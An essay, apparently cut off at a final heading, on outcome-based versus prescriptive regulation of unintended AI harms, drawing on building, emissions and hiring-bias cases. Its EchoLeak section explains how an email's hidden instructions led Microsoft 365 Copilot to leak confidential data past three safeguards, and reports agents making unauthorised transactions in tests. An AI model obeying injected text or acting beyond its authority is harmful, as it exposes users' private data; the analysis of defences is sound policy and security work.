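# Outcome-based regulation of unintended harms from AI: prompt injection and bias

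## What outcome-based regulation is and which AI harms are at issue

Outcome-based regulation sets a result that the regulated party must reach or avoid and leaves that party to work out how. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003), a summary of a Harvard workshop, traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a house builder to make the walls solid and a shipbuilder to make the ship tight. A modern example is a rule that limits workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical without specifying the ventilation. A 1993 executive order directed US federal agencies to prefer such performance objectives wherever feasible.

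Lawmakers now face the same choice over artificial intelligence (AI), including for harms that neither its builders nor its users want. An email assistant may act on instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. A hiring tool may reject women more often than men, though its maker never intended it to. A law could require specific safeguards against such failures, or it could hold companies responsible for the result and let them choose the safeguards. Some engineers would add that better data and software can remove most of the problem without much law.

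### Three kinds of rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by the stage of a company's work that each rule targets. The stages are planning, acting, and producing outputs, which include side effects such as pollution and injuries.

A prescriptive rule intervenes in the acting: it orders a particular design, technology or step. A management-based rule intervenes in the planning: it orders the company to identify its own hazards, decide how to control them and keep records. An outcome-based rule intervenes at the output and says nothing about what came before. (Coglianese and his co-authors call the prescriptive kind "technology-based" or "design" standards, and the outcome-based kind "performance" standards.)

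The management-based kind is the least familiar. In food safety, for example, US meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does little against microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that require each meat and poultry processor to map its production line, find the points where it can control contamination, set its own limit at each point, and write down what it will do when a reading passes the limit. Some rules of this kind require less. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals makes heavy users write a plan for using less of them and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not make them follow the plan.

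Outcome-based rules also vary in how tightly they constrain companies. Coglianese and Nash give the example of plants beside a railway. A loose rule requires that the vegetation not become a fire hazard or block the view, while a tight one requires it to stay at least three feet from the track. The tight rule is easier to obey and enforce, but it leaves the railway less to decide. An even tighter rule, such as one setting how a single pump in a factory must perform, leaves the company almost no freedom. The workshop's participants therefore preferred to think of a spectrum from pure design standards to pure performance standards, with most real rules somewhere between. US rules for passenger trains combine the two by requiring a crash-absorbing design and setting how much of the impact it must absorb in tests.

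Coglianese and Lazer argue that which kind of rule works depends on two conditions. An outcome-based rule is viable if the government can measure the output cheaply. A prescriptive rule is viable if the companies resemble one another and their technology is stable, since one good method will then suit them all. They see the strongest case for management-based rules where neither condition holds. AI technology is not stable, so on their scheme the choice for AI is mostly between regulating results and regulating planning, and it depends on whether anyone can measure the harm.

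### Before harm and after it

An outcome-based rule can apply before anyone is hurt. For example, a regulator can measure what a smokestack emits and order a change before the neighbours get sick. Liability applies after the harm, when a court decides who pays for it, usually without telling the payer what to build. But Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that the prospect of paying damages also gives a company a reason to prevent harm in advance. That reason is stronger when victims are more likely to sue and win.

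Some forms of liability are also more outcome-based than others. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so liability depends on its conduct as well as the harm. A company that has to guess what a court will count as reasonable care is in much the same position as the railway with the loose rule about fire hazards.

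The obvious drawback of waiting until harm occurs is that victims bear the loss first. Curl and Rozenshtein note that victims must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain, and that many people with small losses will never find it worthwhile to sue, even if the losses are large in total.

### Prompt injection and bias

In a prompt injection, someone makes a model follow their instructions by placing text in its input, often inside a document or web page that the model reads. The attack is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one stream of text. The damage depends on what the system can do. A chatbot that only writes may produce a misleading summary, while an agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions such as sending email or making purchases, may forward a company's private files.

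The attacker intends the harm from prompt injection, but the companies that built and deployed the system do not. The law should go after the attacker, but Curl and Rozenshtein observe that the people behind many AI harms are anonymous or abroad, where ordinary enforcement cannot reach them. That leaves the question of whether a company should be held responsible for failing to keep an attacker out.

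Training bias is skew that enters a model through its training data or through the labels marking which examples count as good, without any attacker. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) recounts the standard example, a recruitment program that Amazon built in 2014. Amazon trained it on ten years of résumés, and most of the successful applicants in those years had been men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the program marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and penalised graduates of all-women's colleges. Amazon decided not to use it.

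Algorithmic bias means systematic, unjustified differences between groups in a system's results, whatever their source. Training bias is one common cause, but skewed training data may not produce unequal results if a later step corrects for it. A system can also treat groups unequally when its training data needs no correction, because a developer chose a poor objective or because of how the tool works in use. Kaminski cites US government guidance on disability that gives several examples of this, including a chatbot that screens out anyone with a gap in employment and a game-like test that a blind applicant cannot take.

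A company can foresee a harm without intending it. Nobody at Amazon set out to reject women, but if the company had kept using its hiring tool after 2015, it would have known about the disparity. Much of the harm that matters legally is a result that a company did not intend but could have found by looking.

### Developers and deployers

These cases often involve a developer, which builds the model or system, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work or services. An employer that uses a hiring tool it has bought is a deployer. One company can be both developer and deployer.

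A developer can change the training data, the objective and the model itself, and can train the model to resist injected instructions. A deployer usually can't do any of this, but it can decide what the system is for, which documents it reads, whether it may send email without a person's approval, what score an applicant needs, and whether to use the system at all. For prompt injection, the deployer's choices may matter as much as the developer's, since an assistant that cannot send anything out has far fewer ways to leak a file.

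One principle of tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, is to put responsibility on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein think this is a useful start but admit that people will disagree about who that is in a given case. General-purpose models make the principle harder to apply. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with older single-task systems, whose developers and deployers often worked together and could both foresee the use. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know that someone will use it to rank job applicants. If the deployer then trains the model further on its own examples, nobody can cleanly separate the developer's contribution from the rest, and a court has to reconstruct who changed what. Wang and colleagues do not think this excuses developers,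 who are few, powerful and still in control of the core of the system.

### One résumé screener under three rules

Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for jobs at a large employer, and a screening tool it bought passes 180 of the men (30%) and 72 of the women (18%) on to interview. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. For women, it is 18/30, or 0.6.

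A prescriptive rule might require that at least 40% of the résumés in a screener's training set come from women. An advantage of this rule is that an inspector can check compliance before the screener goes on sale. But the developer can comply just by adding résumés, and if the labels still record whom past managers hired, the model can go on learning those managers' preferences. The ratio may then stay at 0.6 without anyone breaking the law. The rule also does little to constrain an employer that instead asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the applicants. Wang and colleagues find the same mismatch in a New Mexico bill that required disclosure of data sources and of the factors behind an output, which suits a single-task model with an identifiable data set but hardly fits a general-purpose one.

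Under a management-based rule, the employer must assess the risk of discrimination, test for it and document its controls. A competent assessment would find the 0.6. The rule may also require the employer to act on what it finds, but under a planning-only rule like the Massachusetts one, the employer could file the document without changing anything.

An outcome-based rule might require an impact ratio of at least 0.8. The employer would then be in breach regardless of its data or paperwork. If it keeps passing 30% of the men, it must pass at least 24% of the women, which is 96 instead of 72. To comply, it can press the developer to retrain the model, remove the features that cause the disparity, change the cut-off, bring in human reviewers or go back to reading résumés by hand.

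This rule also has problems. The employer needs to know applicants' sex to calculate the ratio. With forty applicants instead of a thousand, chance alone could push the ratio below 0.8. The employer might meet the threshold by interviewing more women and then rejecting them at the next stage. The ratio also doesn't show whether the difference was justified, and mathematical measures of fairness conflict on that question. A legislature could instead omit the threshold and let rejected applicants sue. That would also be outcome-based, but it would take effect only after the 400 women had received their decisions.

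### The argument for regulating results, and the argument against

The argument for outcome-based rules is that regulators do not know which safeguards work, and any they prescribe will become outdated. It also holds that companies know their own systems best and will look for cheaper and better fixes if they are held responsible for the results. On this view, technical fixes are essential, and the law should ensure that someone chooses them, pays for them and faces consequences when they fail.

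Wang and colleagues argue that AI regulation should target uses and impact rather than technical specifications. One general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft contracts and screen tenants. These uses have little in common except technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and those features are poor indicators of harm. Companies can also evade rules based on technical specifications. European law on genetically modified crops targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, which may be as risky or riskier.

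This argument is stronger as a case against technical specifications than as a case for outcome-based rules, because a law can confine itself to one use, such as hiring, and still dictate the means. Wang and colleagues also allow technical rules as a last resort, where other rules are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. One of their candidates is a required filter against fake intimate images of real people, because that harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo. An injected instruction that sends out a mailbox of private files does harm just as quickly.

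The opposing view starts from the point that technical standards can prevent harm, while liability comes late, if at all. Kaminski summarizes the reasons to doubt liability in AI cases: the systems are opaque, so victims struggle to prove what caused the harm; developers can say they did not foresee it; and expert evidence is expensive. Rules that govern a system's design in advance avoid many of these problems. Her account of the first known killing of a pedestrian by a self-driving car, in Arizona in 2018, shows what a case-by-case view can miss. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had not been watching the road. But Uber, which ran the test, had cut the crew from two people to one and overridden the car's own automatic braking. In the manufacturer's later tests, that braking would have avoided the crash in 17 of 20 runs.

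Prescriptive rules also have practical advantages. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which covers the most capable general-purpose systems, accepts that specific rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce than broad principles, though they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with principles under close supervision and moving towards specific rules as knowledge improves. If this is right, the dispute is partly about when to introduce specific rules.

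Legislators have mostly taken neither pure position. Kaminski compared five laws, proposals and frameworks from Europe and the United States and found them converging on what she calls risk regulation, which tries to reduce danger across a whole system, largely in advance. For AI this has mainly meant assessing and mitigating risks, so much of this regulation is management-based. Kaminski had argued for such tools herself, but she notes that they are usually designed on the assumption that the technology will be used, work poorly for harms that are hard to count, and seldom compensate the people who get hurt. Hard-to-count harms are at least as much of a problem for a rule based on an impact ratio.

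When Coglianese and Nash wrote, experience elsewhere had not shown whether performance standards work better than other kinds of rule. Several workshop participants thought them preferable in the vast majority of situations, but the organisers searched the literature, asked colleagues and could not find one systematic study comparing the two.

How well a particular law handles an unintended AI harm depends on the answers to four questions:

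1. What result triggers the duty? It might be an unequal selection rate, a successful attack or a financial loss. Under a negligence rule, it is a loss together with a failure of care.
2. Can anyone measure that result? A screener makes thousands of similar decisions, which yield a rate. A serious prompt injection may happen once, and Coglianese and Nash report that performance standards are much harder to run for rare events, where regulators have to rely on predictions.
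3. Can the party that must answer for the result prevent it? An employer cannot retrain a vendor's model, but it can test the tool and stop using it.
4. What does the rule do before anyone is hurt? It may require a test or block a release, or it may do no more than make a future lawsuit expensive enough to worry about.

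## How outcome-based rules have worked in other industries

There is no systematic comparison of outcome-based rules with other kinds, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Three well-documented ones are New Zealand's building code, the American limit on car exhaust, and the American programme to cut sulphur dioxide from power stations. The sulphur dioxide programme mostly worked, but the building code and the exhaust limit both failed for years before anyone in authority noticed.

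### New Zealand's leaky homes

New Zealand used to prescribe how to build a house. The Building Act 1991 replaced that system with a code of required results, in force from January 1993. The government wanted cheaper building and more innovation. The code required a building to resist water "adequately" and its structural frame to last at least 50 years. A builder could follow an officially approved method or propose an "alternative solution". Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that a council or a private certifier would judge the proposal on tests, expert advice and comparison with the approved methods.

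Mediterranean-style houses then became fashionable. They had no eaves, walled balconies and continuous plaster or fibre-cement cladding, often fixed to the timber frame without a drainage gap. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. New Zealand's rain tends to come with wind, which drove water through cracks in the cladding, and the water then had no way out. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, stress that people made these changes separately and for different reasons, and that nobody chose the combination. Each change removed one of the features that had kept older houses dry.

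The rot was inside sealed walls, so it took years to show. Even a visible leak looked like one faulty part, so builders would replace the part and keep using the design. Buyers took the council's approval to mean the house was weathertight. Mosley (2025), in *Weathertightness, Economic Loss, Equity and Remedies*, describes an extreme case in which the defects in a complex of 61 Auckland townhouses, built around 2000, came to light only in 2024. The price of a unit fell from NZ$850,000 to about NZ$420,000.

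Those owners were too late to sue, because New Zealand law bars claims over building work after ten years. Owners who found the rot in time often had nobody to sue except the council, because builders and architects had traded through limited companies, many of which no longer existed. The negligent parties were jointly and severally liable, so those who could pay also had to cover the shares of those who couldn't. Councils can tax property, so they were often, in Layton's phrase, the "last person standing". The government eventually offered a deal in which it and the council each paid a quarter of the approved repair costs if the owner gave up any claim against them. The owner still had to pay the other half or sue whoever was left.

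In 2009, PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Its central forecast was 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repair and related costs, in 2008 dollars.

The political scientist Peter May, in a 2003 article that Layton quotes, thought the problems would have arisen under the old prescriptive system too, since British Columbia had similar ones under a different regime. But he thought that under the old system officials would very likely have caught them before they became a crisis. Layton doubts that switching to an outcome-based code did any net harm. He converts the NZ$11.3 billion to 1991 prices, discounts it at 8% a year, removes taxes and the failures that would have happened anyway, and arrives at about NZ$1.4 billion. A productivity gain of about 1.8% on the period's building work would have offset that cost.

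This calculation makes the code look too good, because it leaves out damage to residents' health and appears to discount the repairs but not the building work they are compared with. Discounting both at the same rate would raise the required gain to a little over 3%. A gain of that size is still not absurd, but nobody has shown that it occurred.

A columnist in Building Today, a trade magazine, defends the code more bluntly, saying that not one leaky building complied with it. If so, the code set the right goal and the checking failed. I find this mostly convincing as a diagnosis but weak as a defence, because an inspector in 1998 could not observe whether a frame would last 50 years. Councils and certifiers were therefore approving buildings based on predictions.

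Responsibility for meeting the code was also unclear. A 2009 government review found that many designers thought it was the builder's job, while builders thought it was the council's. Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the regime that replaced New Zealand's old one in 2004 as still performance-based but more conservative. A bill that passed its first reading in July 2026 would make each party liable only for its own share of a defect. To protect owners when a builder has vanished, it would also require warranties on most new homes and insurance for designers and engineers, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026).

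### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Unlike the building code, the American limit on nitrogen oxides from cars was a number, 0.044 grams per kilometre for the models at issue, and regulators had a laboratory test for it.

In 2013 a team at West Virginia University put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, on motorways, in city traffic and up a mountain. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that one car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both had passed comfortably in a California laboratory. The team took the road measurements with engines already warm, when emissions should be lower, so cold engines could not explain the gap. The third car stayed at or below the limit except on the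 mountain route, where its emissions were about ten times the limit.

The two worst cars were a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat. Their software detected the laboratory test and ran the pollution controls properly only during it. American law banned such "defeat devices" separately from the emissions limit, so regulators could use a prescriptive rule when the outcome-based one failed.

Researchers discovered Volkswagen's emissions cheating by accident. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* that the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesels sold in America were clean, and paid a university US$69,387 to test them. The final report came out in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted to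 California regulators that they had used a defeat device only in September 2015. Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, write that the deception had by then lasted nearly seven years, and they put the judgment against the company at US$14.7 billion. By 2020, Volkswagen put its total worldwide costs at more than €31 billion.

In the 1990s, makers of heavy truck engines programmed them to meet the emissions limit at the speeds and loads used in the official test, but to burn fuel differently on the open road. Coglianese and Nash report that this resulted in more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides and a US$83 million settlement. They conclude that an outcome-based rule can only be as effective as the test used to check compliance.

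Volkswagen cheated on purpose, so its case is an imperfect guide to unintended harm. But a performance test can also fail to prevent harm when nobody cheats. In *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese gives the example of early American airbags. The safety test used a dummy the size of an average man, so manufacturers designed airbags that opened with the force suited to a man. These airbags killed children and small adults in otherwise minor crashes, which nobody intended, even though every car had passed the test. Regulators later added dummies of other sizes.

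A study reported by SEI, an environmental research institute, found that diesel vehicles emitted 4.6 million tons of nitrogen oxides on top of the 8.6 million expected from official laboratory tests. Trucks and buses accounted for 76% of the excess, so most of it did not come from Volkswagen's cars.

### The sulphur dioxide programme

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations causes acid rain. From the late 1970s, federal rules in effect made new coal plants install scrubbers, which wash sulphur out of the exhaust, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. In 1990 Congress set a ceiling on the whole industry's emissions, to fall to about half the 1980 level, and divided it into allowances of one ton each. A plant had to hold an allowance for every ton it emitted. It could install a scrubber, switch to cleaner coal, run its dirtiest units less, or buy allowances from a plant that had cut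 more than it needed to. The programme began with the 110 dirtiest plants in 1995 and covered nearly all the rest from 2000.

Measurement was much better than in the car or building cases. Plants had to monitor their chimneys continuously and send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. If a monitor broke down, the plant had to fill the gap with deliberately high estimates, so it could not save money by leaving the monitor broken. The fine for each ton emitted without an allowance was US$2,000, rising with inflation, while an allowance usually cost less than US$200. The plant also had to make up for that ton the next year.

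The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins report in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (2013) that SO2 emissions from power stations fell by 36% between 1990 and 2004, while electricity generation from coal rose by 25%. Forecasts from around 1990 put the trading system's annual cost at several billion dollars, but later estimates were closer to one or two billion. Estimates of the saving compared with a prescriptive rule range from 15% to 90%, depending on which hypothetical rule economists use for the comparison.

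Some of this was luck, because the deregulation of American railways in 1980 made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming to the Midwest, and some plants would have switched anyway. That weakens the programme's claim to the whole 36%, but it supports leaving the means open, since a plant that had to build a scrubber would have gained much less from the cheaper coal. Curtis Carlson, Dallas Burtraw and colleagues, in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (2000), found that the freedom to use cheaper coal and better technology accounted for more of the fall in costs than trading did. An AI law could give companies the same freedom over means, but it could hardly copy the trading by letting an employer buy from a fairer competitor the right to discriminate.

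### How much of this carries over to AI

Measurement explains most of the difference between these cases. Instruments at the power stations recorded actual emissions hour by hour during normal operation. Car regulators relied on a short test whose conditions the carmaker knew in advance, and New Zealand's inspectors had only a prediction.

Measuring algorithmic bias can be fairly close to measuring a power station's emissions. A hiring tool can log every decision, so an employer can check selection rates for real applicants every month. These logs fall short of a chimney monitor in one respect, because the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job. That makes it hard to tell whether a difference in selection rates between groups is justified.

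No instrument detects prompt injection as reliably as a chimney monitor measures emissions. A successful attack may look in the logs like an assistant carrying out an ordinary request, so a company that has recorded no attacks may have failed to spot them. The available substitute is to stage attacks and count how many succeed, but this has the same weaknesses as the laboratory test in the Volkswagen case. A developer can train its model to resist the attacks on a published list, and a high score is then weak evidence that the model will resist new ones. Carder and colleagues suggested testing cars on "surprise" or periodically refreshed driving cycles. Varying the staged attacks in the same way should help, though real attackers will also adapt.

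Outsiders also have a harder time investigating AI. The West Virginia team could get a Passat and measure its exhaust without Volkswagen's help. A researcher who suspects an employer's screening tool of bias can do little more than send in fictitious résumés, unless the law gives them access to the records.

How soon someone who can act learns of a fault matters more than how soon the fault causes harm. Acid rain damages lakes and forests over years, but this delay did little harm to the sulphur dioxide programme because the monitor recorded excess emissions within the hour. AI faults can take much longer to discover, even when the damage is instant. A rejected applicant sees one rejection, not the pattern, and a company may not know for months that an assistant has leaked its files. If many employers buy the same biased tool, the pattern can spread in the meantime, as the leaky house design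 did. However, a developer that learns of a flaw can often change the software for all its customers at once, whereas every leaky house needed its own repairs.

The condition that someone can still pay is more likely to hold for some AI companies than for others. Volkswagen was rich and easy to find, and a power station can't leave the country. The largest AI developers are also rich and easy to find, but a small vendor of hiring software may be more like the New Zealand builders, whose companies no longer existed when the claims were made. The deployer, perhaps a hospital or a large employer, will usually still be there. If the law makes everyone involved jointly liable, the deployer may, like the councils, end up paying for faults that were mostly someone else's, while the vendor that could have prevented them most cheaply pays nothing.

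## EchoLeak: prompt injection and the limits of technical defences

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It answers questions by searching the user's email, files and messages. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that a stranger could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public register of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft fixed it before any known theft, which makes it a difficult case for laws that respond to outcomes.

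### The flaw and its repair

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker sent an email that looked like normal business correspondence but contained instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents. The instructions then made Copilot put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's own software send them to the attacker's server, without the employee clicking on anything. Anything that the employee could read and Copilot could retrieve was at risk.

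Microsoft had three safeguards in place. One program looked for injected instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved web addresses limited which sites the software could contact. The attack got past all three, in part by relaying the data through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

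That statement is probably right, though Microsoft had an interest in making it. Victims would have noticed little, because the email told Copilot not to mention it and they would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. But the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own service, so Microsoft was better placed than most victims to check.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

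An assistant like Copilot combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any documents the search has found into a single stream of text, and the model predicts what text should come next. Developers mark the different parts and train the model to prioritise their own instructions, but this only makes the model less likely to follow a command in a document. The priority is a learned tendency, so an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

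Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form, such as in the surname box, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the database the program's command and the form's contents separately, so that it never runs the contents. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), warns that language models have no equivalent defence, because they do not enforce a boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Checking the input is also harder, because ordinary prose has no valid format to check against, as a date in a form field does.

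Making the model ignore every instruction it finds in a document wouldn't work either. A user may ask an assistant to deal with the to-do list in a colleague's email, in which case the model should follow the instructions in the email. Whether a sentence counts as data or an instruction depends on what the user wanted, which the model has to infer.

### The available defences and what they cost

Training inconveniences users the least because it removes no features. The developer exposes the model to many injected instructions and rewards it for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learns to hijack other models while those models learn to resist it. The attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against an older model, GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to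 The Hacker News (2026), the success rate of one class of attack fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports on research in which training agents on more attacks made them easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same attack thousands of times.

Input filters screen text before the model reads it. They are cheap, they catch crude and familiar attacks, and the operator can update them without retraining the model. They also raise false alarms. For example, a filter may block a security newsletter because it quotes an attack. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began stripping some links and images from outside content before Copilot reads it. This closes one route for attacks but also removes material that a user might have wanted.

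Restricted permissions limit the damage when a model does follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2025), a programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. But it also makes an assistant much less useful, since one that can't read outside email can't summarise an inbox. It is also hard to be sure that no way to send data out remains, as the attack worked even though Copilot could not send email on its own.

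Other defences separate trusted from untrusted text. The simple version puts labels around outside content and tells the model not to obey anything inside them, but this works only if the model complies. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and academic colleagues, relies on ordinary software instead. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "find the meeting notes, extract the address, send the file there". A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the address. An instruction injected into those documents might corrupt the address, but it can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any transfer that the security policy forbids.

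*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Giving up seven percentage points seems a good trade for a bank or a hospital. But somebody has to write the security policies, and the design suits tasks that the first model can plan before it reads anything, which excludes the colleague's to-do list. CaMeL also doesn't stop a document from making the assistant produce a false summary.

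Human confirmation means the agent must ask before it sends, buys or deletes something. Blockchain News describes a version in ChatGPT that shows the user what information is about to be sent and blocks the transfer unless the user agrees. Confirmation protects against the most serious actions, but it takes time, and people who see dozens of requests a day tend to approve them without reading them.

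OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, comparing unwanted actions with and without a policy that told the model when to ask for approval. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate of unwanted outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks were no rarer. The tests measured the agents' own mistakes and involved no attacker. They also relied on the model to recognise when the policy applied, which a hijacked model might fail to do. Requiring approval would have done little to stop EchoLeak unless it covered every outside address the software contacted, because the data left as soon as the answer appeared on the screen.

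### Measured failure rates

Published evaluations often overstate how well defences work because they test them against attacks designed before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, using adaptive attackers, who adjust their method to each defence. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

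Developers now publish prompt injection figures for their own models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. In OpenAI's internal test of indirect attacks, where the instructions arrive in third-party content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a lower figure than Astra's for another model in the same family. About one attack in 480 therefore succeeded against Astra, and about one in 35 against GPT-6 Sol.

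A rate per attempt doesn't reveal how a system holds up against an attacker who keeps trying. Some tests have measured that directly:

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
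| GPT-5.6 Sol | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Coding, tools and computer use | 15 | 8.5% |

The Claude figures are Anthropic's, as reported by VentureBeat, which noted that no other developer in its comparison published how attack success grows with repeated attempts. The GPT figures come from a benchmark of 1,810 attacks by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark of this kind.

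If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 attempts and 99% for 500. Even at Astra's rate of 0.21%, an attacker who sent 500 emails, which costs almost nothing, would have a 65% chance of at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent, as the Claude results demonstrate. If they were, a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt would have grown to 79% after eight attempts, but reaching that rate took 200. Apparently, nearly all attacks fail on some tasks but soon succeed on others, so persistence helps the attacker less than the formula implies. But dependence can also increase the harm when a product has many customers. An email that works against one company's assistant may also work against thousands of others that run the same software, harming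 those companies all at once.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks that developers may never eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can eliminate SQL injection, and advises companies to design systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post about its Atlas browser that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and compared it to scams. Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks controls for their AI agents, said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

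The drop from 27.0% to 8.5% between one model and the next is still a large improvement, and a low failure rate may be good enough for an agent that can't do much damage. For an agent that can read a company's confidential files, the test results support using permissions and separation as the main defence, with training and filters to reduce how often it is needed.

### Outcome-based law applied to a near miss

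Liability would not have applied in the EchoLeak case, because a customer who lost nothing has no damages to claim, however dangerous the flaw was. The US Supreme Court similarly held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm that never materialises does not by itself let someone sue for damages in federal court. The European Union's product liability rules can treat a security flaw as a defect, but they also require damage.

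Microsoft fixed the flaw anyway. Aim Labs could publish, corporate customers could leave, and a real theft could have led to lawsuits. The prospect of liability may therefore have contributed, but one case can't show how much each motive mattered. The case is also favourable because the people who found the flaw chose to report it. Even so, the repair took about four months from the first report, and customers didn't know during that time that they were exposed. A liability rule sets no deadline for such a repair unless someone is harmed.

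A regulator could instead apply an outcome-based rule before harm, by setting a maximum success rate for staged attacks. The table shows that Claude Opus 4.6 would pass or fail depending on whether the regulator tested coding or screen use, and on whether the attacker had one attempt or 200. The rule would have to specify both, along with the attacker's skill, and someone would have to keep replacing the attacks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November, so a certificate for one version might describe a model that customers had already stopped using.

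A regulator could get new attacks for its tests from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a large competition in indirect prompt injection, which Gray Swan ran with people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes. The regulator would need to keep developers from seeing the attacks in advance. It would also have to test finished products, because EchoLeak depended on gaps in the software around the model, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

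If an attacker does cause a loss, the choice between negligence and strict liability matters a great deal, because no known defence is complete. Under negligence, a court would ask whether the company had taken reasonable care. Microsoft could point to three safeguards, but a claimant could answer that filters have a poor record against adaptive attackers and that Microsoft could have kept strangers' emails apart from confidential files. If the company had used every sensible defence and an attack still succeeded, the victim would bear the loss.

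Under strict liability, the company would pay in both situations. That would give it a reason to consider whether a feature is worth offering, for instance whether Copilot should read outside email by default. Negligence courts seldom examine that choice, since they usually ask how carefully a company did something rather than whether it should have done it. The argument for strict liability is therefore stronger for prompt injection than for a flaw that a careful programmer could have removed. However, companies may withdraw useful features or pass the cost of insurance on to customers. Several US bills would make AI companies liable for what their agents do, on varying terms.

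### What the law would have required after a leak

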